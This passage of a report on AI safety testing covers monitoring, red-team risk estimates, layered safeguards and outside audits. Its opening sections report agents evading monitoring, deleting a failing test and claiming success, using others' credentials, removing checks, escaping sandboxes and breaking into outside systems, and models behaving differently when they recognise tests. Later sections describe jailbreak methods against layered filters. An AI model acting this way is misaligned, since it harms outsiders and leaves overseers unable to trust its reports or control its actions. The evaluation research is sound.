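Replaying a recorded incident, as OpenAI did with its agents' escape in July, solves part of this problem because the events really happened. Business Standard reports that OpenAI has also tested its monitoring against agents' attempts to evade or disable it. Replays are good for checking whether a monitor would catch the same thing again. They are less useful for predicting what a new model would do, because the recording doesn't include responses to actions the original model didn't take. If testers invent those responses, the test becomes a simulation again.

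Data from real use lacks most of the artificial clues found in tests. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, written for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe cases of agents evading monitoring, and about 2% severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success. One agent deleted a test that it couldn't get to work, then announced that it had converted the set of tests.

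A developer can use a sample of real sessions to estimate how often common problems occur, but the sample could easily miss a rare disaster. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions has only about an 8% chance of appearing in a sample of 8,600. Data from real use also arrives only after release, when any harm in it has already happened. OpenAI tries to avoid this delay by running new models on anonymised past conversations before release, although the simulated parts can still lead a model to detect the test.

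OpenAI also gives auditing agents a lot of computing power and has them search for failures. According to Infobae, the agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. This kind of search can find problems that no fixed test would include, but it doesn't show how often those problems occur in ordinary use.

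Retesting after release catches changes in the model, its settings and its users. But old questions may be in the new model's training data, so a better score can result from training on those questions. New questions avoid this but make it harder to tell whether a change in score comes from the model or the test. Testers could use both, keeping some old questions private for comparison.

### A realistic test can do real damage

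The most realistic test of an agent would give it real tools, real websites and internet access, and would switch off the usual safeguards to show how the model behaves without them. Some recent tests came close to this by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes Claude models that reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of three organisations.

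Less dramatic tests can also affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but none of the organisations had volunteered to take part in a test.

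Ryan reports that after its incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and began monitoring the remaining web-search tests in real time. This protects other people's systems, but it leaves testers knowing less about how agents behave online, where many customers will use them.

Siren is an attempted compromise in which an agent that escapes from the first sandbox lands in a second one with no connection to the outside world. Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models did so in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Oscar O'Rahilly, one of the researchers, said that extra training against breaking rules could be a main reason for the improvement. But Mythos 5.2 also had the highest rate of test awareness in Anthropic's audits, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. The Siren rates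 are consistent with both explanations. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), the rates also don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use, partly because the models ran without the protections of the released products.

No one could responsibly run a fully realistic test of the biology assistant, because it would mean asking novices to try to make a dangerous pathogen. Hong and colleagues therefore used tasks that only model the steps. If the assistant could also order genetic material, testers could give it real documents, a real budget and an exact copy of a supplier's website, and make sure that the final order never reached a supplier. But the order is the step where the assistant's behaviour matters most, and a strong model might well notice that it was fake.

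## How does a test result become an estimate of the remaining risk?

A good test of the biology assistant's safeguards shows which dangerous requests attackers got answered and how long it took them. To decide whether to release the assistant, its developer needs to know how much harm it is likely to cause. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case by Clymer and colleagues as one way to estimate that harm from the test results. The safety case converts attackers' hours into expected harm per year and compares the result with a limit set in advance.

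### From attackers' hours to deaths per year

In Clymer and colleagues' procedure, specialists first write a representative set of the requests a novice would need to make along one route to a weapon. Red team members then try to get the assistant to fulfil them, in any order. They can reword a request, split it up, or piece the answer together from several conversations. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). The developer plots each red team member's successes against time spent, then combines the curves.

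Bans need a separate test, because attackers who keep losing their accounts spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer bans nobody but tells attackers when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. Another team estimates how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't use.

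As an invented example, suppose a novice using the unprotected assistant would ask 20 dangerous questions a month. Red team members take a month to get 20 answers past the safeguards, and would have lost ten accounts to bans in that time. If each new account takes three days to open, the bans add another month. Each month of useful work would therefore take a novice three months in total, including one month getting past the safeguards and one month replacing accounts.

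The next step is to estimate how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of time (the time-cost curve) and how long novices are willing to keep trying. Clymer and colleagues combine these as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm from each success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how much time novices will spend. The integral is just the average chance of success. Safeguards change p(t) by making everything take longer:

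p_protected(t + E) = p_unprotected(t)

where E is the time it takes to get the answers needed for t months of work past the safeguards. A novice can still reach the same chance of success, but some will have given up by then.

Suppose ten novices make an attempt each year and each success kills 1,000 people.

| Time the novice will spend | Share of novices | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with protected assistant |
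|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 9 months | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Average | | 0.08% | 0.92% | 0.16% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 8 | 92 | 16 |

With the protected assistant, nine months of effort yields three months of useful work, so the last column shows the same 1% that a user of the unprotected assistant reaches after three months. A novice who gives up after one month gets only ten days of useful work and has no chance of success, because Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.

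Eight people a year would die even if the developer released nothing. The protected assistant adds eight expected deaths a year to that baseline, and the unprotected one would add 84. If the developer had set a limit of ten added deaths per year, it could release the protected assistant. (The paper's formula for the risk without an assistant uses the unprotected assistant's success curve, which looks like a misprint.)

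The bans strongly affect this estimate. If getting a new account took no time, each month of useful work would take two months instead of three. The protected assistant would then add about 24 deaths per year, using linear interpolation between the table's rows for the missing success rates.

The shape of the attackers' curve also affects the risk estimate. Suppose an attacker spends two months finding a universal jailbreak and can then ask anything without further delay. The first 20 answers take as long as before, but someone who keeps going for nine months now gets seven months of useful work, and the added risk rises to about 35 deaths per year. The developer in the safety case retrains its safeguards every day to prevent this. In the test, it also retrains them after every three fulfilled requests, the most its experts think a novice could use in a day. Otherwise, a red team member could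 finish the whole set of requests before the first update.

### What has to be conservative

An estimate of eight deaths supports release only if the developer has avoided optimistic assumptions at each step. The safety case depends on these claims:

| Claim | How it could be too optimistic |
|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along the chosen route | A trained biologist might benefit too |
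| The test requests represent what a novice would ask | An easier set of questions leads to the same weapon |
| The safeguards in use are at least as strong as those tested | A later update weakens a filter |
| Red team members are at least as able, well resourced and motivated as novices | Contractors get bored, or own shares in the developer |
| The model behaves in the test as it does in use | It recognises the test and refuses more often |
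| The test doesn't overstate the time that bans cost | Stolen identities are easy to buy |
| The risk model doesn't understate current risk | More people attempt an attack than experts expect |
| The developer can reduce a rising risk within a month, before it passes the limit | A new jailbreak lets attackers finish sooner |
| The safeguards stay in place | The developer removes one to save money |

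Developers can address several of these. For example, Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring people with a record of evading safeguards, paying them for successes, dropping those who do much worse than the rest, and barring anyone who owns shares in the company.

Later evidence has weakened the claim about the model's behaviour. Clymer and colleagues supported it partly by arguing in 2025 that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Since then, researchers have found models that recognise many tests and sometimes behave differently in them. This can make the estimate unreliable even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

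The weakest claim is that the risk model doesn't understate current risk. It requires estimates of how many people will try, how long they will persist and how many people each success would kill, and the only support offered for it is expert judgement. When biosecurity forecasters considered a similar question, the middle half of their answers covered a 200-fold range. Better red-teaming can't narrow that range, because the forecasters weren't disagreeing about the safeguards.

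The model also assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed and that AI affects risk only by saving time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three ways AI can help attackers: each attack may be more likely to succeed, attackers may launch more attacks, and they may be able to attack larger or better-defended victims. If the protected assistant encouraged 15 novices a year to try instead of ten, it would add 16 deaths instead of eight, even though each novice's chance of success stayed the same.

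Clymer and colleagues justify the one-month deadline with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. Novices need time to use it, so in their example, risk took three months to pass the limit. They assumed the number of attempts wouldn't change, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak becomes widely known. They accept that the approach doesn't work for harms an attacker could cause in a few days or with a handful of requests.

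### What a clean result proves

Suppose the attackers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. As before, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Attempts without a breach | Failure rate could be as high as |
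|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

So 300 attempts without a breach are compatible with safeguards that fail once in every 100 attempts. Against such safeguards, a novice would need about 2,000 requests to get 20 answers, if no one banned them first. A single breach in 300 attempts would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%, so the difference between a perfect record and one failure is smaller than it looks.

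Developers can easily overestimate how many independent attempts they have tested. If ten people make 30 attempts each and all 300 fail, success may still depend almost entirely on whether a person has found a method that works. In that case the developer has in effect tested only ten attackers, and up to 26% of similar attackers might succeed, at 95% confidence. Having the same ten people make ten times as many requests would do little to lower that figure.

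Attackers also learn from their failures, as Touzet and colleagues point out, so the 3/n rule gives the minimum uncertainty that remains after a clean result. The bound is still useful for planning a test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends further testing with a larger sample whenever the confidence interval overlaps the limit. If the biology assistant's safeguards must fail less than 0.5% of the time, 300 clean attempts aren't enough, and the developer would need about 600. Knowing this beforehand, the developer can decide whether it has the resources to test the claim it wants to make.

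### When several layers share a weakness

In the earlier example, three layers that each miss 10% of dangerous requests let through only 0.1% if they fail independently. Suppose instead that half of each layer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, such as requests in a language that was rare in their training data. Those requests make up 5% of all dangerous requests and get past all three layers. The layers' other failures rarely coincide and add only about 0.01%, so about 5% of dangerous requests get through, roughly fifty times as many as with independent layers.

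| Layers | Missed if independent | Missed with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% |

After the second layer, more layers with the same weakness add almost no protection. Closing the blind spot would cut the three-layer system's miss rate to about 0.01%. Even if only a tenth of each layer's misses were shared, 1.1% of requests would get through all three layers, about ten times as many as if the layers failed independently.

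For any two layers that see the same request,

Chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Independence means that ρ is zero. In the blind-spot example, ρ is about 0.47.

Nuclear engineers use a similar calculation for common-cause failures. In the simplest version, they assume that a fixed fraction of each component's failures, called the beta factor, also disables its duplicates. Beta is one half in the blind-spot example. Engineers can estimate it from records of pumps and generators at many plants, and reduce it by using different designs or putting duplicates in separate places. Someone could have found the Fukushima generators' shared weakness on a map of the site, but a developer usually has to attack two filters, not just inspect them, to find out what both will miss.

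### Seven safeguards tested together

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model that is fairly easy to jailbreak. Two safeguards check for odd text, two monitor the model's internal activity, and one adds instructions that encourage refusals. Another makes several scrambled copies of a request and takes a majority vote on the responses. The last is a guard model, a separate AI model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers.

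The researchers used 100 harmful requests and repeated each attack three times. Their main attack was a program that combined and altered stock sentences to disguise a request. The attack assumed knowledge of which defence was in place.

| Safeguards on Vicuna-7B | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven together | 2% |
| Best of the other six, alone | 65% |
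| Those six together | 57% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection. Adding the other six layers made no difference that the test could detect. When each of five of those layers was attacked alone, attacks succeeded about as often as with no safeguards, so listing seven layers greatly overstated the protection.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also checked whether tests of individual safeguards could predict how the combination would perform. When they separately attacked each of the six safeguards other than the guard model, 47% of attacks beat all six. When they attacked the six together, 57% succeeded. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given 14%, which is too low partly because it counts the model's own refusals six times. Four pairs of safeguards also did worse together than the separate tests predicted, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

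One possible explanation is that safeguards around the same model share its weaknesses. The researchers expected this, but their results can be explained without it. When they attacked the unprotected model twice, the two runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. They couldn't show that any pair of safeguards shared more failures than that. Excluding the guard model, the average correlation between pairs of safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171 after adjusting for how easily the unprotected model answered each request. The shared weakness therefore seems to lie largely in the requests that Vicuna answers easily. If so, a developer may gain more from retraining the model on those requests than from buying another filter.

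The guard model, the best safeguard, let through 3% of attacks that combined stock sentences. When another AI model rewrote each request instead, 19% got through, even though this attacker typically made 24 tries per request rather than 720. Unlike a flood, an attacker can switch to whichever method the safeguards handle worst, so a correlation measured under one attack may not hold under the next.

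On a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily, all seven safeguards together stopped all 300 attacks. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate could still be 1%, or higher because the attacks covered only 100 different requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that they found no successful attack within their budget, not that the failure rate is zero. The protected model also refused all 500 harmless requests in the test. Even Vicuna, with all seven safeguards, refused 83% of one set of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from the separate tests.

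Both models are small and old, the attacks were single messages, and commercial developers may combine safeguards more carefully, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the biology assistant. But predictions from separate tests were too optimistic in every comparison with enough successful attacks to tell. In one of these, on Llama 2, six safeguards let through 6.3% of attacks instead of the predicted 1.3%. The biology assistant's developer should therefore test the complete system as well as its parts. Testing bans separately, as in the safety case, saves work but may not reveal how bans interact with the filters whose logs trigger them.

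### The safety margin in the EU Code

A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the estimated risk and the highest acceptable risk. The estimate of eight deaths for the biology assistant is 20% below the limit of ten. Whether that margin is enough depends on how wrong the estimate could be.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with the AI Act, requires such a margin. Companies that sign it must allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

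- **The source of the risk.** A model may become more capable after the developer has assessed it.
- **The assessment.** Testers may draw out less than the model can do, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
- **The safeguards.** Someone may get round them, switch them off or turn them against their purpose.

The Code requires a margin "appropriate" for the risk but doesn't specify its size. The invented example shows how a developer could work one out. If better tools made novices with the unprotected assistant 50% more likely to succeed, the protected assistant would add 16 deaths instead of eight. If getting new accounts also took no time, it would add 40. The margin must be a factor of five to cover both errors, so the developer should release the assistant only if the ordinary estimate is two deaths or fewer.

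A developer that has already assumed free accounts and better tools shouldn't also divide its limit by five, because that could count the same error twice. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative assessments risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. It's clearer to make a best estimate first and show the allowance for each error separately.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* builds the margin into the danger threshold. For example, it suggests acting when a model is halfway to the level of a human expert. It also suggests setting some thresholds without giving credit for safeguards. This protects against overrated safeguards, but a developer with excellent safeguards would have to act as early as one with none.

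There is little public evidence of how far companies apply the Code's margin. Companies must describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, so outsiders who see only a published framework may not know how large the margins are. The Code also lets companies express risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", and nobody can measure a 20% margin below "critical". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), company frameworks typically don't use explicit quantitative risk thresholds, and outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited. Stelling and colleagues found a framework that set its limit at "material uplift", meaning help beyond other public tools, but didn't define how much help was material, so a company using it couldn't show that it had stayed well below the limit.

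*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common limits for all companies. For cyber and biological misuse, the limits would be based on expected harm, accounting for how people can cause it and how the company releases the model. This would at least allow a margin to be expressed in a unit of harm, such as deaths. For AI that automates AI research, the paper uses the observed rate of AI progress instead, so a margin in deaths wouldn't make sense for every kind of danger.

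### Varying severity as well as failure rate

A sensitivity analysis varies the inputs to see how much each one affects the result. Developers who have spent months testing their safeguards may vary only the failure rate and keep the number of deaths fixed. But in Clymer and colleagues' model, a tenfold error in the harm per success makes the final estimate wrong by the same factor.

These are the added deaths per year in the invented example:

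| Safeguards | 100 deaths per success | 1,000 deaths per success | 10,000 deaths per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work as measured | 0.8 | 8 | 80 |
| New accounts cost no time | 2.4 | 24 | 240 |
| Fail completely | 8.4 | 84 | 840 |

With a limit of ten expected deaths, the assistant would pass even without working safeguards if each success killed 100 people. If each success killed 10,000, it would fail even with the safeguards working as measured. The developer's decision depends at least as much on the number of deaths per success as on how well the safeguards work, but safeguard tests provide evidence only about the safeguards.

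The middle column may underestimate the harm because it assumes an outbreak that kills 1,000 people, while the outbreak in the reverse stress test killed at least 1,000. If the sizes of such outbreaks follow the Pareto curve described earlier, the average one would kill 3,000 people with an exponent of 1.5 and 11,000 with an exponent of 1.1. The assistant would then add 24 or 88 deaths per year, with the same safeguards.

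A developer can also combine the uncertainties in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value for each input from a range and records the result. For a very simple version, suppose the six combinations in the top two rows are equally likely. Three of them exceed the limit, and the average is 59 deaths per year. The limit in the safety case applies to expected harm, so the developer should compare it with 59. Using the best guess for each input gives eight, because that calculation leaves out the severe cases.

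Varying severity can also show the value of measures that aren't applied to the AI model. In the infection example, stopping the spread after 45 days instead of 60 cut deaths from 819 to 102. A similar improvement in public health would lower the assistant's added risk from eight deaths to about one. Clymer and colleagues' model can represent this as a fall in D. Because the developer doesn't control the public health response, counting on this reduction would be reasonable only if someone had tested that response too.

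### Are such numbers worth having?

The obvious objection is that such an estimate looks more precise than it is. "Eight deaths per year" comes from multiplying several guesses, but a manager might read it as a measurement and treat the difference between eight and ten as meaningful. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantifying AI risk, warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise ones. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". A company that wants to release a product could also adjust the guesses until the answer falls below its limit, and the calculation would look more scientific than a plain statement that the risk seemed acceptable.

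Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is generally better than none. The developer has to decide about release either way, and even a decision made without numbers depends on assumptions about how many people will try to cause harm and how many would die. Writing these assumptions down as numbers lets others challenge them. Touzet and colleagues add that numbers help people compare scenarios, find the steps where precautions would help most, decide what to study next, and state how confident they are.

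The reply is stronger for some uses than for others. In the invented example, the safeguards remove about 90% of the risk that the unprotected assistant would add, reducing it from 84 deaths to eight. That percentage doesn't depend on the number of attempts or the deaths per success, because both cancel out. It still depends on how long novices will persist and how much the safeguards delay them, but red team results provide direct evidence of the delay. The developer can use the percentage to compare two filters or to decide whether stricter identity checks are worthwhile.

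Whether the remaining 10% is acceptable depends on the two numbers that cancelled out, which are the hardest to estimate. A developer could reasonably report that its safeguards remove most of the added risk and that the rest might cause between 1 and 240 deaths per year. That range won't settle the release decision, but it shows that the most useful next step may be to gather better evidence on how far an outbreak would spread.

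## How can outside challenge be built into the test?

The developer of the biology assistant made dozens of choices to reach its estimate of eight added deaths a year, from which requests the red team tried to how many people a successful attack would kill. If it hires an outside firm to send the same requests again and count the refusals, the firm can check the developer's count, but not whether the requests were too easy or the assumed death toll too low. In an external challenge, independent people question those choices, and their objections can change the result.

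### What makes a challenge effective

American bank supervisors call this "effective challenge". The term appears in the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which covered banks' mathematical models, including those for stress tests. It meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depended on "incentives, competence, and influence". The supervisors thought it was important in good times, when estimates of losses can become too optimistic, as they did before 2008.

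Supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea and calls for challengers with expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. But it isn't enforceable, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of both, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. AI developers can borrow the idea, but the guidance doesn't explain how to apply it.

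In a bank, the challengers are often employees who didn't build the model and have no stake in whether it passes. An AI developer could set up a similar team, but if the whole company depends on the next release, it may be hard to find employees without a stake in it.

Hiring outsiders doesn't guarantee an effective challenge either. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR explained why its early work with the developers of GPT-4 and Claude shouldn't count as an audit of either model. It had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone else what it found. There was no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release, and it didn't have enough access for a proper evaluation. METR had relevant expertise but no standing to change a decision. OFHEO had a similar problem with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

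### Where a challenger can enter

A challenger can question the biology assistant's test at six points.

| Point of entry | A question the challenger might ask | Optimistic error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing scenarios and severity | Why would the outbreak stop at 1,000 deaths? | Treating the worst case on record as the worst possible |
| Setting attacker assumptions | Why does the novice have no knowledgeable friend and no second AI model? | Preparing for a weaker attacker than the real one |
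| Attacking the safeguards | What happens if we split the requests across 50 accounts? | Assuming there is no way through because the developer's team found none |
| Rating the findings | Why did this answer score 0.5 for usefulness instead of 1? | Playing down a breach that would delay release |
| Reviewing the written argument | What supports the figure of ten attempts a year? | Treating a guess as evidence |
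| Retesting after fixes | Does the fix also stop a reworded attack? | Treating a patch for one attack as a cure for the weakness |

The stage at which a challenger joins the test can matter more than the challenger's skill. In the invented example, a challenger who showed that attackers lose no time getting new accounts would triple the estimate of added deaths, while one who showed that the assumed death toll per attack was ten times too low would raise it tenfold. But a challenger who joins when the red team starts work may never get to discuss the death toll.

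Ratings can also change the estimate without anyone noticing. The red team took a month to get 20 useful answers. If a grader who is lenient toward the safeguards gives each answer half marks, the month's work counts as only ten, and the safeguards appear to delay attackers twice as long.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed outside assessments of AI up to December 2025. Most examined what models could do or tended to do, and few examined safeguards or a company's safety culture. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has already chosen. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence made a similar complaint at a workshop, reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

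Developers partly accept the case for outside challenge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says outsiders can help assess both capabilities and mitigations by confirming claims, adding independence or supplying expertise. But it recommends this only "where appropriate". If developers decide when it's appropriate, they can keep the assumptions they least want to defend out of the outside review.

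### How much the challenger can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside testers. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes from a version without refusals or filters. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal calculations and retrain it on chosen data. White-box access lets them examine and alter the model's internal activity, retrain it however they like, and inspect the filters directly.

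Tests that examine only a model's outputs can miss serious risks. A tester who could only question the released version of gpt-oss would have seen it score zero on biological risks, but not what it could do once retrained. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered dangerous abilities that tests of its outputs had missed. They also cite evidence that output-only methods are unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input).

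Deeper access can also make rare failures easier to find. Suppose a model starts to comply with a dangerous request once in 10,000 tries. A tester who asks 300 times has a 97% chance of seeing only refusals. But a tester who can read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word may see the small chance of compliance after one request.

The biology assistant's users can't retrain it. A dangerous answer from a retrained copy therefore shows what could happen if someone stole the weights or got past every safeguard, but not how often that would happen.

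Documents can be as useful as access to the model. Someone who knew that the assistant's bans relied on the filters' logs could see in an afternoon that one faulty update would disable both the filters and the bans, while someone who could only send requests might never find out. Charnock and colleagues list the design of filters and monitors among the information developers could share.

Even outsiders with good access depend on what the company shows them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and think that only an audit at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company. They don't think the two highest levels are feasible yet.

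### How long the challenger gets

The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of a model, according to Charnock and colleagues. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra and narrowed its assessment to fit, but was then given four days.

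In a week or two, testers can find obvious weaknesses using tools they already have, but they usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that went wrong. They may also stop before a weak defence starts to fail, as could have happened in Deep and colleagues' tests.

The 3/n rule shows roughly how much the extra time helps. If a team makes 30 independent attempts a day and none succeeds, four days of testing shows only that the failure rate is probably below 2.5%. After 20 days, the bound falls to 0.5%, the level the biology assistant's safeguards had to meet in the earlier example.

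### Who chooses and pays the challenger

Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when companies pay the people who check them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They suggest requiring auditors to disclose financial ties, standardising contracts so companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and making people wait before moving between the industry and its auditors.

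SecureBio sometimes lets companies cover the cost of an assessment, but never if the payment depends on the results, and it discloses the funding in its public reports. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

Refusing fees removes only part of the pressure on evaluators. An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing report may still lose access to the next model, and the developer doesn't have to say why. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Developers could pay into a common fund run by someone else, who would choose the evaluators, but this would help only if developers had to give access to whoever the fund chose.

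### Publication and legal protection

A challenger who can't publish has little influence once the developer starts ignoring their findings. SecureBio publishes its own reports alongside the developer's when public disclosure is appropriate. Developers see each report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

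Some findings shouldn't be public, such as a jailbreak that defeated the biology assistant and the answers it produced. ISED, a Canadian government department, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators report their methods, the version they tested and their uncertainty, but withhold details that could enable misuse. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, including how the results affect decisions. With such a report, readers could judge whether a test was hard without learning how to repeat the attack.

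Evaluators also need protection for their own secrets, especially their test requests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without this protection, people can't fully trust an evaluator's independence or results. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the tasks it has shared.

Legal protection matters most to researchers whom the developer hasn't invited. Someone who tests the biology assistant by writing jailbreaks and opening new accounts after each ban may be breaking its terms of use. The researcher could lose access or face a lawsuit, while an attacker planning a serious crime is unlikely to care about either. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, rules that protect people who test in good faith. Researchers would have to follow established good practice to be protected,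 and the rules would have to ensure that someone remains liable for harm. A safe harbour might cover a researcher who reports a jailbreak privately, for example, but not one who posts it on a forum.

### What developers object to

Developers worry that outsiders will leak their secrets or misuse their models, and Charnock and colleagues take both risks seriously. A tester could work out a model's size and parts of its design from its word probabilities, or use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might accidentally pass on what they learn. The paper's remedies include giving access through an interface so that the weights never leave the developer's servers, using accounts that expire, recording everything testers do, and letting them read sensitive documents only on site.

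Brundage and colleagues add that companies already share confidential information with financial auditors and potential buyers. That is a good argument for sharing documents, but a weaker one for sharing an unprotected model that could help someone make a weapon, because a leak could kill people as well as lose money. The developer has good reason to limit that version to a few vetted people. Some newer tools for protecting both sides aren't ready for routine use. Charnock and colleagues say these tools need to become more efficient on very large computations.

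Keeping test prompts secret from the developer seems easier. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's prompts. Three Google DeepMind researchers expect this guarantee to matter most in cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

Outside testing also takes employees' time and can delay a release. Standard terms would shorten the negotiations, and the developer could appoint one person to coordinate the work. Testers could start on an earlier version of the model while the developer finishes the final one. But Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change a lot in 20 business days, so the testers would then need to repeat their most important attacks on the final version.

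The shortage of experts is harder to overcome. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with enough expertise have probably already had contact with the companies. Strict rules about independence would leave even fewer eligible experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations combine their specialists, and Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also evaluate models.

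The shortage probably matters less for judging severity. Few people know how to examine a model's internal activity, but many epidemiologists can estimate how far an infection would spread, and most of them don't depend on AI companies for work. A developer that can't find an independent red team could still find independent people to challenge its estimate of the death toll.

### A protocol for the biology assistant

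The protocol below combines ideas from several sources. The combination is an illustration, and the sources don't propose it as a whole.

| Step | What happens | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Appoint | An outside body chooses the challengers from an accredited list. They disclose their ties to the developer and receive a fixed fee whatever they find | Brundage and colleagues on accreditation and disclosure, SecureBio on fees; the outside choice is an addition |
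| 2. Set scenarios | The developer and the challengers each write down scenarios, attackers and death tolls before seeing the other's | Adapted from Ord and colleagues' proposal for two teams |
| 3. Give access | For 20 business days, the challengers can use the release version and one without safeguards, and can read how the filters and bans work | SecureBio on versions, Charnock and colleagues on information, the EU code on time |
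| 4. Attack | The challengers play a novice with $30,000 and an expert, and the developer can't see their requests | Clymer and colleagues on the novice, MINT Research on hidden requests |
| 5. Rate | The challengers rate each finding. The developer can correct facts but can't change ratings | Brundage and colleagues |
| 6. Review | The challengers read the full safety case and mark every claim that rests only on judgement | The AI Security Institute on outside review; the marking is an addition |
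| 7. Retest | After each fix, the challengers attack again with requests the developer has never seen | Adapted from SecureBio's private tasks |
| 8. Report | The board gets the full report, and the public gets one without dangerous details | Brundage and colleagues, SecureBio |

Suppose both sides agree after the tests that the safeguards remove about 90% of the risk the unprotected assistant would add, but still disagree about how many people a successful attack would kill. They record both views.

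| | Developer | Challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Reason | The authorities would stop the spread after about 60 days | Some outbreaks would last longer, and those would cause most of the deaths |
| Added deaths per year | 8 | 24 |
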